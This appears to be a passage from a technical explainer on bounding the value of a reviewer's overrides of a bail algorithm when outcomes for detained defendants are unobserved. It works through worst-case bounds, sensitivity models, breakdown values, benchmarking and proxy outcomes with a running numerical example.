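In the second row, some uncertainty about the agreed detentions remains. Both policies detain the same 2,200 people, so they cancel from the count of offenders released. But the analyst still has to divide by the number of would-be offenders in the whole caseload, which may include some of the 2,200. Something similar happens in the third row because the policies detain different numbers of people.

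Direct comparison gains nothing for the measure in the last row. Guerdan and colleagues call this measure positive predictive value, the share of positive decisions that turn out to have outcome 1. In medical testing, it is the share of tested patients who have the condition. In the bail log, with release coded as 1, it is the offence rate among the people a policy releases. This rate excludes people whom both policies detain, so they create no shared uncertainty for direct comparison to remove. The reviewer's rate is known exactly, at 1,480 out of 7,200, and only the algorithm's rate depends on m.

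The theorem also has a version for other ways of valuing outcomes, with a gain of at least 2α(u₀₀ + u₀₁), where u₀₀ and u₀₁ are the values placed on detaining a harmless person and a would-be offender. This bound works for accuracy, where one value is 1 and the other is 0. It overstates the gain when both values are positive, because the proof lets the numbers of harmless people and would-be offenders among the agreed detentions vary independently, although they must add up to 2,200. If the two values were equal, for instance, the agreed detentions would create no uncertainty.

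Direct comparison works for any rule that an analyst can compute from the recorded facts, including one the court has never used. The width of the bounds depends on how many of the people the reviewer detained would be released under the rule. The reviewer beats a rule that detains everyone by exactly 4,240, which is the 5,720 harmless people she released minus the 1,480 offenders she released. If the rule released everyone, the comparison would depend on what all 2,800 people she detained would have done if released, which is uncertain.

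The narrower, direct range has a small drawback. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, it contained the true difference less often than ranges from separate scoring when samples were small, because the needless width of those ranges offset some of the estimation error. An analyst with a short log should therefore add a margin for sampling error to the direct range.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* applies the same principle to a harder question, whether another algorithm could be both more accurate and fairer than the one in use. The analyst must assume the same values for the missing outcomes when evaluating the current algorithm and every alternative. Even with no assumption about how the outcomes went missing, the analyst can sometimes construct a single alternative that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever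 the missing outcomes are.

### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

Manski (1995) argues in *Learning about Social Programs from Experiments with Random Assignment of Treatments* that findings about social programmes need to be widely credible, and that weaker assumptions make them so. His case for the bounds is that people with different views can all accept them. A software vendor might insist that the reviewer detained harmless people, while the judges insist that she caught dangerous ones. Each side can choose a value of m that supports its claim, and the log can't rule out either value. But both must accept that the total lies between −200 and +1,000, so the vendor would be wrong, on any assumption, to claim that overrides caused 500 extra errors.

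Manski also recommends using the bounds to check models with stronger assumptions. If a model's estimate falls outside the bounds, something in the model is wrong. The standard estimate of +40 from the example log falls inside them, but this is only weak support for it, because so does every other number in the range that corresponds to a possible m.

Economists were slow to adopt bounds. By Manski's account, they were used to looking for single values and generally thought that bounds were hard to estimate and rarely informative. Guerdan and colleagues also say that intervals without further assumptions tend to be uninformative, although Ben-Michael and colleagues found such bounds informative in the Dane County trial.

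Critics can also object that the extremes are implausible. For m to be 0, the reviewer must have picked 600 people who would not have offended, from a group in which a fifth of those she released did. If she had chosen at random, the probability of this would be less than 1 in 10^50. She would have needed very good information about who was dangerous, and used it to pick people who were not. For m to be 600, she would have needed equally good information and used it correctly, which is hard to believe of a judge who sees each defendant for a few minutes.

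This is a good objection to treating −200 and +1,000 as likely results, but the bounds don't imply that those values, or the middle of the range, are likely. The midpoint, +400, is what the overrides would be worth if exactly half of the 600 would have offended, and the log contains no evidence for that. Some statisticians would assign a probability to each possible pattern of missing outcomes. Manski, describing such a proposal by the statistician Donald Rubin, points out that it is feasible only once the analyst has narrowed the possibilities to a fairly small set, which requires outside knowledge.

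Although the bounds assume nothing about the reviewer, they do assume that the log records every offence. If 50 of the 800 people released by lenient overrides committed offences that the court never recorded, the known gain would be 300 instead of 400, and the range would move to −300 to +900. Guerdan and colleagues point to another assumption, that a decision about one person doesn't change another's outcome. In medicine, this fails if testing one patient stops an infection from reaching another. In a bail court, it might fail if two defendants would offend only together.

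The critics' objection is most useful when it leads to a claim about m that people can debate. The overrides are worth 2m − 200 in total, so they do net harm only if m is below 100, meaning that fewer than one in six of the people she detained would have offended. The rate among the people she released with the same recorded facts was one in five. Her overrides therefore helped if the people she detained were at least as dangerous as those she released. This assumption is much weaker than unconfoundedness because it allows her to have known a great deal that the log doesn't record, but it would be false for a judge who detained people for looking nervous if the nervous ones were the safest.

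## How do sensitivity models limit what the reviewer might have known?

The worst-case bounds are consistent with all 600 people the reviewer detained going on to offend if released, or none of them. A sensitivity model rules out these extremes by limiting how strongly private information could connect her decisions to the outcomes.

Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, trace the method to the debate about smoking. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers got lung cancer more often. A year later, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the whole association. A genetic effect that strong seemed unlikely, so the calculation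 strengthened the case against smoking even though nobody had measured the predisposition.

### The marginal sensitivity model

Much recent work uses the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. It concerns the odds of release, meaning the chance of release divided by the chance of detention. An analyst who knows only the recorded facts X would put these odds at one value, and an analyst who also knew the private information U would put them at another. The model assumes that the two values differ by at most a factor Λ:

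1/Λ ≤ (odds of release given X and U) / (odds of release given X) ≤ Λ.

U must contain enough information that, among people with the same X and U, the decision is unrelated to who would offend. Setting the sensitivity parameter Λ to 1 gives unconfoundedness, and letting it grow without limit gives the worst-case bounds.

In the example log, the reviewer released 6,400 of 7,000 people with the same recorded facts and detained 600, so the odds of release were 10.7 to 1. With Λ = 2, knowing U could lower them to 5.3 to 1 or raise them to 21.3 to 1. The chance of detention, 8.6% on average, would then be between 4.5% and 15.8%.

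The model can allow a reviewer with a firm rule, such as always detaining a defendant who has threatened a victim. If U recorded the threat, the odds of release after one would be zero, which no finite Λ allows. But the model requires only that some suitable U exists, and U need not include everything she noticed. Zhao and colleagues follow a suggestion by the statistician James Robins and use the potential outcome as U. Λ then limits how far the odds of release for would-be offenders, and for everyone else, can differ from the overall odds. A judge who detained people whenever the local football team lost would satisfy the model with Λ = 1, because her decisions would be unrelated to who would offend.

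### From odds of release to offence rates

Let μ₁ be the offence rate among released people with recorded facts X, and μ₀ the rate at which the detained people with the same facts would have offended. The log shows μ₁ but not μ₀. Bayes' rule connects them to the odds in the model:

(odds of release for would-be offenders) / (odds of release for everyone) = μ₁/μ₀.

Counting people in the log gives the same result. The reviewer released 1,280 would-be offenders and detained m, so the odds of release for would-be offenders were 1,280/m. The odds for everyone were 6,400/600. Dividing the would-be offenders' odds by everyone's odds gives (1,280/6,400) / (m/600), which is μ₁/μ₀.

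The model keeps this ratio between 1/Λ and Λ, so μ₀ must lie between μ₁/Λ and Λμ₁. The same reasoning applies to people who would not offend, whose ratio is (1 − μ₁)/(1 − μ₀). It puts μ₀ between 1 − Λ(1 − μ₁) and 1 − (1 − μ₁)/Λ. Both conditions must hold, so

max(μ₁/Λ, 1 − Λ(1 − μ₁)) ≤ μ₀ ≤ min(Λμ₁, 1 − (1 − μ₁)/Λ).

Rambachan and colleagues prove a simpler version that uses only the condition on would-be offenders. In the example, where μ₁ is 20%, it gives the same answer until Λ reaches 4. At Λ = 5 it would allow all 600 detained people to be would-be offenders. The reviewer would then have released every harmless person, making their odds of release infinite, which the condition on harmless people rules out. Adding that condition lowers the maximum to 84%.

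### The example log at different values of Λ

Multiplying the limits on μ₀ by 600 gives the range for m. The strict overrides are worth 2m − 600, and the lenient overrides add their known gain of 400.

| Λ | Would-be offenders among the 600 detained | Value of strict overrides | Value of all overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unconfoundedness) | 120 | −360 | +40 |
| 1.5 | 80 to 180 | −440 to −240 | −40 to +160 |
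| 2 | 60 to 240 | −480 to −120 | −80 to +280 |
| 3 | 40 to 360 | −520 to +120 | −120 to +520 |
| 5 | 24 to 504 | −552 to +408 | −152 to +808 |
| No limit | 0 to 600 | −600 to +600 | −200 to +1,000 |

The upper end moves much faster than the lower end. Only 20% of the released people offended, so the rate among the detained has far more room to be above that figure than below it.

At Λ = 2 the strict overrides do net harm everywhere in the range, but much of this result follows from the choice of Λ. When 20% of the released offend, Λ = 2 means that at most 40% of the people the reviewer detained would have offended, and strict overrides need 50% to break even. Λ must be at least 3.5 to allow for a reviewer who was right in 70% of her strict overrides. A small Λ assumes that private information has little value, much as unconfoundedness assumes that it has none. The choice of Λ therefore needs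 its own defence, because the result at Λ = 2 is informative only if the court has a reason to think that no reviewer could have known more than this value allows.

Recording more facts about each defendant can narrow these bounds, although it can't narrow the worst-case bounds. Suppose the clerk had noted something that divides the 6,400 released people into 1,600 with an offence rate of 68% and 4,800 with a rate of 4%. Suppose the reviewer detained the same proportion of each group, 150 people from the first and 450 from the second. At Λ = 2 the formula now puts m between 63 and 162, instead of between 60 and 240. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) shows the same effect for normally distributed outcomes, where the width of the bounds is proportional to the variation that the recorded facts leave unexplained. If those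 facts predicted the outcome perfectly, private information could make no difference at any Λ.

The model can also determine whether overrides helped or hurt overall when both decisions have uncertain results, which worst-case bounds never can. In the hospital example, doctors overrode the algorithm for 1,400 patients, and 1,190 of them (85%) had a good year. Suppose that among patients with the same recorded facts whose doctors followed the algorithm's advice, 80% had a good year. With Λ = 1.2, between 76% and 83.3% of the 1,400 would have had a good year under the algorithm's choice, so the overrides gained between 23 and 126 good years. With Λ = 1.5, the range is −23 to +210, so the overrides could have helped or hurt.

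### Rosenbaum's model

An older model, which Paul Rosenbaum developed from 1987 onwards, compares two people with the same recorded facts but different private information. It assumes that their odds of release differ by at most a factor of Γ. The marginal model instead compares each person with the average for everyone who has the same record.

For a yes-or-no outcome, Bayes' rule turns Rosenbaum's limit into a limit on the odds of offending, which can differ between the detained and the released by at most a factor of Γ. In the example log, the odds among the released are 1 to 4. With Γ = 2, the odds among the detained are between 1 to 8 and 1 to 2, so between 11.1% and 33.3% of them would have offended. The total value of all overrides is then between −67 and +200, a narrower range than the −80 to +280 at Λ = 2.

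The same number is a stricter limit in Rosenbaum's model because two people can be further from each other than either is from the average. If one person's odds are Λ times the average and another's are the average divided by Λ, their odds differ by a factor of Λ², so a limit of Λ in the marginal model permits a Γ as large as Λ². Conversely, a limit of Γ in Rosenbaum's model guarantees that Λ is no larger than Γ, because the average lies between the extremes. Allowing for the reviewer who was right 70% of the time requires Λ = 3.5 in the marginal model or Γ = 9.3 in Rosenbaum's. Comparing sensitivity parameters from two studies therefore requires knowing which model each study used.

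Rosenbaum designed his model for studies that match treated people with similar untreated people, and Zhao and colleagues present the marginal model as a version that suits weighting estimators. The marginal model also helps when an analyst wants the average effect of treating everyone compared with treating no one, which is the difference between two unknown averages. Dorn and Guo prove that both averages can reach their extremes at the same time under this model, so subtracting one bound from the other gives a sharp bound on the effect. Earlier researchers needed an additional symmetry assumption to show this under Rosenbaum's model.

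### Estimating the bounds from a real log

A real log contains many kinds of defendant. When the outcome is yes or no, the analyst can estimate the offence rate among released defendants of each kind, apply the formula to each rate, and average the results over the jailed defendants. Statisticians have mostly used weights instead, which also work when the outcome is an amount, such as how much a borrower fails to repay.

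The first step is to estimate each person's chance of release, e, from the recorded facts. Each released person then represents (1 − e)/e detained people with the same facts, which is 600/6,400, or about 0.094, in the example. If the reviewer had private information, this weight could be wrong by a factor of up to Λ in either direction. At Λ = 2, it could be anywhere from 0.047 to 0.188.

Zhao and colleagues search the permitted weights for the combinations that give the lowest and highest average outcome. The average is highest when everyone whose outcome is above some threshold receives the largest permitted weight and everyone else receives the smallest. The search only has to try each possible threshold, so it takes hardly any longer than computing the ordinary estimate.

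The next step is to allow for sampling error. An analyst could calculate a confidence interval for every possible pattern of private information and report the lowest and highest ends, but the formula for the standard error is too complicated for that. Zhao and colleagues use the percentile bootstrap:

1. Draw a new log of 10,000 cases from the original, with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
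2. Re-estimate the chances of release and calculate the lower and upper bounds.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. For a 95% interval, take the 2.5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 97.5th percentile of the upper bounds.

The bootstrap interval is provably at least as wide as the one the complicated method would give, so in large samples it covers the whole range of possible values at least 95% of the time. For the example log at Λ = 2, the bootstrap would widen the range from [−80, +280] to about [−150, +340].

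### Why the early bounds were too wide

Zhao and colleagues' search permits some weights that contradict the log, which shows that the reviewer detained 600 people. At Λ = 2, the offence rate is highest when the 1,280 released offenders get the largest weight and the 5,120 other released people get the smallest. Each group then represents 240 detained people, so the method reports a rate of 240 out of 480, or 50%. But if at most 240 of the 600 detained people would have offended, the highest possible rate is 40%, as in the formula. At the other extreme, the weights add up to 1,020 detained people and give a rate of 5.9%, although the lowest possible rate is 10%. Using the method's rates, the overrides would appear to be worth anything from −129 to +400.

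With many kinds of defendant, the weights can also misstate how common each kind is. They might overrepresent people with long criminal records and underrepresent those with short ones, although the log shows how many of each the reviewer detained. Dorn and Guo give an example in which this error has no limit. A coin flip decides who receives treatment, and the outcome is normally distributed around a recorded characteristic, with variance 1. At Λ = 2 the true bounds on the average outcome are −0.27 and +0.27, but the earlier method multiplies them by at least √(σ² + 1), where σ² is the variance of the recorded characteristic. With σ = 3 they are more than three times too wide. An analyst whose bounds included zero for this reason might wrongly conclude that a small amount of private information could overturn a result.

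Tan recognised in 2006 that the weights should reproduce the mix of recorded facts. For characteristics such as age or income, this means infinitely many conditions, and Tan considered it impractical to impose them all. Dorn and Guo prove that one condition for each bound is enough.

Suppose a bank wants to know the highest average loss it could have suffered on the applicants it refused, at Λ = 2. In the worst case, among approved applicants with the same record, the third with the largest losses count double and the other two-thirds count half. The weights still average 1, because 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1. For any Λ, the cutoff between the two groups is the Λ/(Λ + 1) quantile of these applicants' losses. The bank estimates this cutoff for each kind of applicant, then allows only weights that reproduce the cutoff's average over all applicants. Dorn and Guo call this method quantile balancing.

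If the bank estimates the line badly, the bounds become too wide rather than too narrow, at least in large samples. In simulations with 500 cases, intervals meant to cover the whole range 90% of the time did so 85.4% of the time with a linear model of the line and 95.5% of the time with a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method. Zhao and colleagues' intervals always covered it. Dorn and Guo's guarantees for the estimator assume a continuous outcome. A bail court with a yes-or-no outcome can instead use the formula for μ₀, which is already sharp.

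### Doubly robust versions and recent work

The formula multiplies any error in the estimated offence rate by as much as Λ, and flexible machine-learning models often need a lot of data before their errors become small. Guerdan and colleagues therefore give a doubly robust estimator for bounds under the marginal model, and Rambachan and colleagues develop similar ones for their own bounds. As with the standard estimates, the analyst corrects the model using its prediction errors among released people. The remaining error is roughly the product of the errors in the offending and release models, so two errors of 10% leave one of about 1%. This corrects mistakes in estimating the bounds but doesn't help if the analyst's Λ is too small.

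Researchers have since used the model to choose decision rules as well as to evaluate them. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule with the best worst-case result at a given Λ. An earlier method (Kallus and Zhou, 2021) recommended overly cautious rules because its bounds were loose, and it could not use many machine-learning estimates of the probability of each decision. Jin and colleagues derive the worst case exactly and allow such estimates. In data on Head Start, a US preschool programme, a method that assumes unconfoundedness would enrol no children, while theirs gives priority to children from poorer families whose mothers have less education.

 

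Park, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability*, study a different hidden group, people who would take up a treatment only if offered it. When the analyst uses only the average and range of the outcome, their bounds have the same form as the formula for μ₀. When outcomes are not simply yes or no, they show that using the full distribution can give tighter bounds. In one example with outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, it narrows the bounds from 0.167–0.833 to 0.333–0.667. A bank that records how much of each loan it lost should therefore use the full distribution of losses rather than reduce it to an average.

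Some decisions are amounts, such as a bail payment or a credit limit, and have no simple odds. Several groups have extended the marginal model to such decisions. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (Zhang, 2026) instead limits how quickly the outcome and the chance of each decision can change as the amount changes.

### Limiting the average influence

As Zhao and colleagues point out, Λ caps the largest deviation across all recorded facts and outcomes. If the reviewer knows a lot about one kind of case, the analyst therefore has to raise Λ for every kind.

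Suppose the log recorded the charge, and 60 of the 600 strict overrides involved domestic violence. Victims often speak at those hearings, so the analyst sets Λ to 5 for those cases and 1.5 for the rest. If 20% of released people offend in each group, m lies between 74 and 212, and all overrides together are worth between −51 and +225. Setting Λ to 5 for all 600 would widen that range to between −152 and +808.

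If the analyst doesn't know which cases the reviewer has extra knowledge about, she can limit the average factor over the strict overrides and let it be higher in some kinds of case than in others. The average here is 1.85, and with that limit the overrides are worth between −70 and +244, whichever cases the extra knowledge is about. But a limit on the average only loosely restricts the factor in any one group, so a court that wanted to know whether the 60 domestic violence overrides did good would still need a limit for those cases alone.

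### Limiting outcomes instead of decisions

Rambachan and colleagues doubt that analysts can reason well about Λ. A log records past decisions by judges, doctors or managers, and it may be hard to tell how unrecorded facts influenced those decisions. Several people may also have shaped one decision. For example, a loan exists only if the bank offers it and the applicant accepts, and an analyst who understands the bank's rules may know little about why applicants turn offers down.

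One proposed sensitivity model limits the outcomes directly. The analyst might assume that detained people, if released, would have offended at between half and twice the rate of released people with the same recorded facts. In the example, this puts μ₀ between 10% and 40%, the same range as Λ = 2. Because the limit is a ratio, it scales with the offending rate for each kind of defendant. Where 4% of released people offend, it allows at most 8% among the detained, whereas a fixed gap of 20 percentage points would allow 24%.

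Researchers had already used something like sensitivity models informally. Rambachan and colleagues cite the bail study by Kleinberg and Lakkaraju's team, which repeated its evaluation with different assumed rates of missed court dates among detained defendants. They also cite lending studies that guess the default rate among rejected applicants by adjusting the rate among accepted ones.

The limits can also come from a proxy, a related outcome that the analyst observes for everyone. For example, a bank may know whether refused applicants defaulted on a credit card elsewhere. Suppose that card and loan outcomes agree for 85% of approved applicants, and that 30% of refused applicants defaulted on a card. If the outcomes would agree equally often among the refused, their loan default rate would be within 15 points of 30%, or between 15% and 45%. This assumption could also fail, for example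 if people protect their credit cards more carefully when they can't borrow elsewhere.

For a yes-or-no outcome, each value of m corresponds to a limit in every model. For the example log, the table gives the smallest limit that allows each value of m.

| Would-be offenders among the 600 | Offence rate compared with the released | Gap in percentage points | Λ | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5 times | −10 | 2 | 2.25 |
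| 120 | equal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 240 | 2 times | +20 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 420 | 3.5 times | +50 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| 504 | 4.2 times | +64 | 5 | 21 |
| 600 | 5 times | +80 | no finite value | no finite value |

Converting Λ into offence rates weakens the objection to it, because an analyst who finds odds of release hard to judge can ask whether the offence rates are believable. The conversion can also expose a careless choice. Allowing the detained to be five times as risky sounds similar to setting Λ = 5, but it permits a case where all 600 would offend if released, which no finite Λ does.

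The available evidence determines which form is easier to defend. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the short hearings are evidence about how much judges could have learned. A bank with credit records for the applicants it refused has better evidence about outcomes. The two forms are also no longer interchangeable when the outcome is an amount, because a limit on the average doesn't restrict the rest of the distribution, while the marginal model restricts the whole distribution.

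Guerdan and colleagues use this common ground in their method for comparing policies. They convert each assumption into a lowest and highest offence rate for every kind of person the reviewer detained, and the rest of the calculation is the same whichever assumption is used. Direct comparison still matters. Suppose the 3,000 people whom the algorithm would detain also share the same recorded facts. At Λ = 2, between 12.5% and 50% of the 2,200 agreed detentions involve would-be offenders. Scoring the reviewer and the algorithm separately would give a range 2,010 wide, while comparing them directly would give a range 360 wide.

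## How large an influence of private information should be allowed?

The example log contains no information about Λ. It would look the same whether 120 of the 600 detained people would have offended, which requires a Λ of at least 1, or 420 would have, which requires at least 3.5. An analyst can look outside the log for a reason to prefer one limit over another, or instead work out how large Λ would have to be to change the conclusion.

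### Breakdown values

A breakdown value is the smallest value of a sensitivity parameter at which a conclusion no longer holds. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) traces the idea to Cornfield's work on smoking and credits Horowitz and Manski (1995) with the first formal definition. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (2020) equivalently defines it as the furthest an analyst can relax unconfoundedness and still draw the conclusion.

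Under unconfoundedness, the overrides in the example log produce an overall gain, but the strict ones produce a loss. The overall gain disappears if only 16.7% of the people detained would have offended. The lowest offence rate the marginal model allows is 20%/Λ, which falls to 16.7% at Λ = 1.2. The strict overrides break even if 50% of the people detained would have offended. The highest rate the model allows is 20% × Λ, which rises to 50% at Λ = 2.5.

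| Conclusion | Offence rate among the detained at which it fails | Λ | Rosenbaum's Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All overrides together produced a net gain | 16.7% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| Strict overrides produced a net loss | 50% | 2.5 | 4 |

The value of 1.2 shows that the overall gain is fragile, but it isn't evidence of harm. Just above 1.2, the range runs from a tiny loss to a gain of about 90. The gain remains positive at any Λ if the people the reviewer detained were at least as risky as those she released.

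The value of 2.5 only restates the break-even point, since 50% is 2.5 times 20%. It is a measure of how well the reviewer would have had to choose, so although it looks more reassuring to someone who wants to abolish strict overrides, it is not evidence about whether she chose that well.

Both values depend on other choices, such as how much worse an offence is than a needless detention. If it is 1.5 times as bad, the total is exactly zero even under unconfoundedness, so there is no gain to overturn. The total is also uncertain because of sampling error, with a 95% confidence interval at Λ = 1 that runs from about −25 to +105 and so includes zero. For the strict overrides, allowing for sampling error lowers the breakdown value only slightly, to about 2.4.

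An analyst who doubts two assumptions at once can plot a breakdown frontier, which shows every pair of values at which the conclusion fails. For example, if the court failed to record 10 offences by people released in lenient overrides, the conclusion that there is an overall gain fails at Λ = 1.09. If 20 offences are missing, it already fails at Λ = 1.

Rambachan and colleagues calculated a breakdown value from 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Among funded loans, a credit score's mean squared error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those with above-median incomes. The gap could disappear if unfunded applicants could be up to 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same record. Judging whether that is plausible requires knowing why loans went unfunded. Some applicants had probably found a better offer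 elsewhere, and they might be safer than average.

### Using recorded facts as a yardstick

Analysts most often judge whether a given Λ is large by benchmarking. They hide a recorded fact, measure how much this changes the estimated odds of the decision, and use that change as a guide to how much an unrecorded fact might matter.

Jin and colleagues used data on 3,826 children to set Λ for the Head Start preschool programme. They estimated each child's odds of enrolment from all the recorded facts, then again leaving out one fact at a time, and calculated the factor by which the odds changed. For each fact, they took the 95th percentile of this factor across children. It was largest for family income, at 3.6, followed by the mother's aptitude test score, at 2.6, and smallest for the child's gender, at 1.5. They set Λ to 3.6, although the recommended policy was stable for values between 1.5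 and 4.

Suppose the clerk in the example had recorded whether each of the 7,000 defendants had a job. The reviewer released 4,700 of the 5,000 who did and 1,700 of the 2,000 who didn't. The odds of release are 15.7 to 1 with a job and 5.7 to 1 without, compared with 10.7 to 1 overall, so leaving job status out of the log misstates a defendant's odds by a factor of up to 1.9. An analyst who believed that nothing else the reviewer noticed mattered more than a job would set Λ to 1.9. At that limit, the strict overrides would still be a net loss, and the overall result could be a gain or a loss.

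Using recorded facts to benchmark the influence of hidden ones depends mostly on the belief that the two are comparable. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that a benchmark doesn't limit the hidden factor unless the analyst assumes that hidden and recorded facts are, in effect, interchangeable. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) warns against using benchmarks to rule out confounding. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025), an analyst using the marginal sensitivity model must assume that omitting the hidden fact causes the same worst-case error for an individual as omitting the recorded one.

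A benchmark can mislead even when the unrecorded fact resembles a recorded one. In a simulation for *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024), the two were identical in every way, yet simply hiding the recorded fact badly understated the influence of the unrecorded one. Recorded facts can also overlap, so hiding a defendant's convictions may change little if the log still lists his arrests. Analysts can hide groups of facts together to address this, and *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) averages the results over all sets of a given size.

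Some sensitivity parameters also have a misleading scale. Economists often take a value of 1 on one popular parameter to mean that hidden facts matter as much as recorded ones. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) shows that the value that indicates equal importance can depend on unknown features of the data, and recommends alternatives without this problem.

### Building the yardstick into the model

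Formal benchmarking is one way to fix this. In *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2022), the analyst states how strong the hidden fact is relative to a particular recorded fact, and a formula converts this comparison into sensitivity parameters. A formal method of this kind recovered the correct values in the policing simulation.

*Calibrated sensitivity models* (McClean, Branson and Kennedy, 2024) makes the comparison part of the assumption by limiting hidden confounding to a chosen multiple of the confounding from recorded facts. The analyst must then state which recorded facts she is using for comparison, and she can account for the sampling error in measuring their confounding.

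That error can be large. In data on 5,000 births in Pennsylvania, a mother's smoking lowered birth weight by an estimated 272 grams. Leaving out parents' education, the recorded variable that mattered most, moved the estimate by 47 grams, with a confidence interval from 0 to 118. By the point estimates, hidden confounding would have to be more than five times as large to explain away the effect. With sampling error included, three times as large would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

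McClean and colleagues concede that someone could choose the facts, or the way of measuring them, to make a result look robust. The job example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose 18% of released people with a job offended, and 25.5% of those without. With jobs recorded, the standard estimate of m is 131 and the overrides are worth +61. Hiding jobs brings the value back to +40, a change of 21. By this measure, private information would have to matter nearly three times as much as a job to erase the +61 gain. Measured by the odds of release, however, the gain breaks down at Λ = 1.3, and a job alone changes the odds by a factor of 1.9, so private information that mattered less than a job could erase the gain.

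These measures give opposite impressions of the same log because Λ allows for the worst possible link between the reviewer's decisions and the outcomes. Having a job strongly influences her decisions but is only loosely connected to offending. An analyst who reports a benchmark should therefore report how the hidden fact would affect the estimate as well as the decision.

### Do recorded facts resemble what a reviewer notices?

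Benchmarking seems most reasonable when the missing facts are similar to the recorded ones, such as one more item from a family's background. But courts keep reviewers because they can respond to information that forms don't ask for. In the Dane County trial, a defence lawyer might tell the judge about a defendant's family and work, and each judge also read a police officer's account of the arrest.

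Using the recorded facts to estimate the influence of private information could overstate that influence. Designers of risk scores look for the facts that best predict misconduct, so the facts they leave out may be weaker predictors. The estimate could also be too low. A judge who sees a recommendation knows that the algorithm has already counted the defendant's convictions. Among people with the same recommendation, convictions might hardly affect her, while an unrecorded threat to a victim could determine her decision.

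Rare facts are especially hard to benchmark. Suppose 210 of the 7,000 defendants had threatened a victim, and the reviewer detained 180 of them. Knowing about a threat lowers the odds of release by a factor of 64. For the other 97% of defendants, knowing that there was no threat raises the odds by a factor of 1.4. If the log had recorded threats, a benchmark set at the 95th percentile of these factors would be 1.4, and one set at the maximum would be 64.

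Neither benchmark is a good limit on Λ. If 80% of the people who made threats would have offended, and threats were the only private information, m would be 227. Allowing for this value requires a Λ of 1.9, so the lower benchmark would exclude the true m. The higher benchmark would give almost the same range as no limit.

### Prior distributions

An analyst can assign probabilities to different strengths of private information instead of imposing a single limit. Jung and colleagues give each defendant a hidden score that represents everything the judge knew that is missing from the data. Their model has three equations, which give the probability that the judge sets bail, that the defendant misses a court date after release, and that the defendant misses one after bail. Each probability depends on the recorded facts and the hidden score, and the score's influence can differ between ten groups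 of defendants.

The analyst starts with prior distributions, which express how plausible different strengths of influence are before she looks at the decision log, and then uses the log to update them. The result is a credible interval, which contains the true value with a stated probability if the model and priors are right.

They used this method on 165,055 cases of nonviolent offences from a large US city. Judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers then considered rules that would set bail only for defendants above some level of predicted risk. For rules that would release almost everyone, the credible intervals for missed court dates lay above the standard estimate, as expected if judges had set bail for people who were riskier than their records suggested. The intervals widened as the rules moved away from what judges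 actually did. Even so, some rules would have released more people than the judges did, with fewer missed court dates.

To test the method, Jung and colleagues built artificial data in which they knew every outcome, then hid most of the recorded facts. The intervals contained the true results and were narrower when fewer important facts were hidden. Fixed limits that let a hidden factor double or triple the odds of bail and of missing court did worse. Their ranges often missed the true results, and the width of those ranges hardly changed with the amount hidden.

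This is good evidence that a fixed limit can fail, but the test shares a weakness with benchmarking, because the hidden facts were ones the court had recorded. Jung and colleagues also acknowledge that their method still needs outside information, which comes from the priors and the form of the equations instead of a choice of Λ.

One of their priors matters a great deal for overrides. To make estimation easier, they require that a higher hidden score raise both the chance that the judge sets bail and the chance that the defendant misses court. A similar requirement in the example log would make the detained at least as risky as the released, which would rule out a reviewer who detains harmless people because they look nervous. By assumption, m would then be at least 120 and the overall gain at least 40.

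### A correlation between decisions and risk

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes private information with a single correlation. The study used 1,891 early cases from the Dane County trial to test whether seeing the algorithm's scores changed judges' decisions for defendants at different levels of risk.

Their model gives each case two unobserved scores, one for the judge's inclination to be severe and one for the defendant's risk. Recorded facts explain part of each score, and the unexplained parts follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Unconfoundedness means that ρ is zero, so the judge's unexplained severity is unrelated to the defendant's unexplained risk. They repeated the analysis with ρ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. The results were largely consistent, though estimates for women, who made up about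 a fifth of the cases, were often very uncertain.

A correlation may be easier to picture than a ratio of odds, but its size is just as hard to judge. In a two-decision version of the model for the example log, correlations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 would mean that about 23%, 26% and 40% of the detained would have offended. The last figure equals the upper limit at Λ = 2. Strict overrides would need a correlation of about 0.4 to break even, so an analyst who stopped at 0.3 would never find a net benefit from them. She would also have to try negative values to allow for a reviewer who misreads the defendants.

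### Outcomes that everyone has

A proxy outcome, such as the credit card defaults in the lending example, can replace some of this guesswork with data. In symbols, Rambachan and colleagues' assumption of equal agreement is

P(Y\* = proxy | D = 0, X) = P(Y\* = proxy | D = 1, X).

Let a be this rate of agreement, which the analyst can measure among released people, and let q be the share of detained people for whom the proxy equals 1. The offence rate among the detained must then lie between |a + q − 1| and 1 − |a − q|.

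For a bail court, the proxy might be a new arrest in the year after the case ends, when most defendants are free. Suppose the proxy matches pretrial offending for 85% of released defendants, and 35% of detained defendants have such an arrest. Then between 20% and 50% of the detained defendants would have offended before trial if released, so m is between 120 and 300 and the overrides are worth between +40 and +400. The court would know that the overrides did more good than harm without having to choose Λ.

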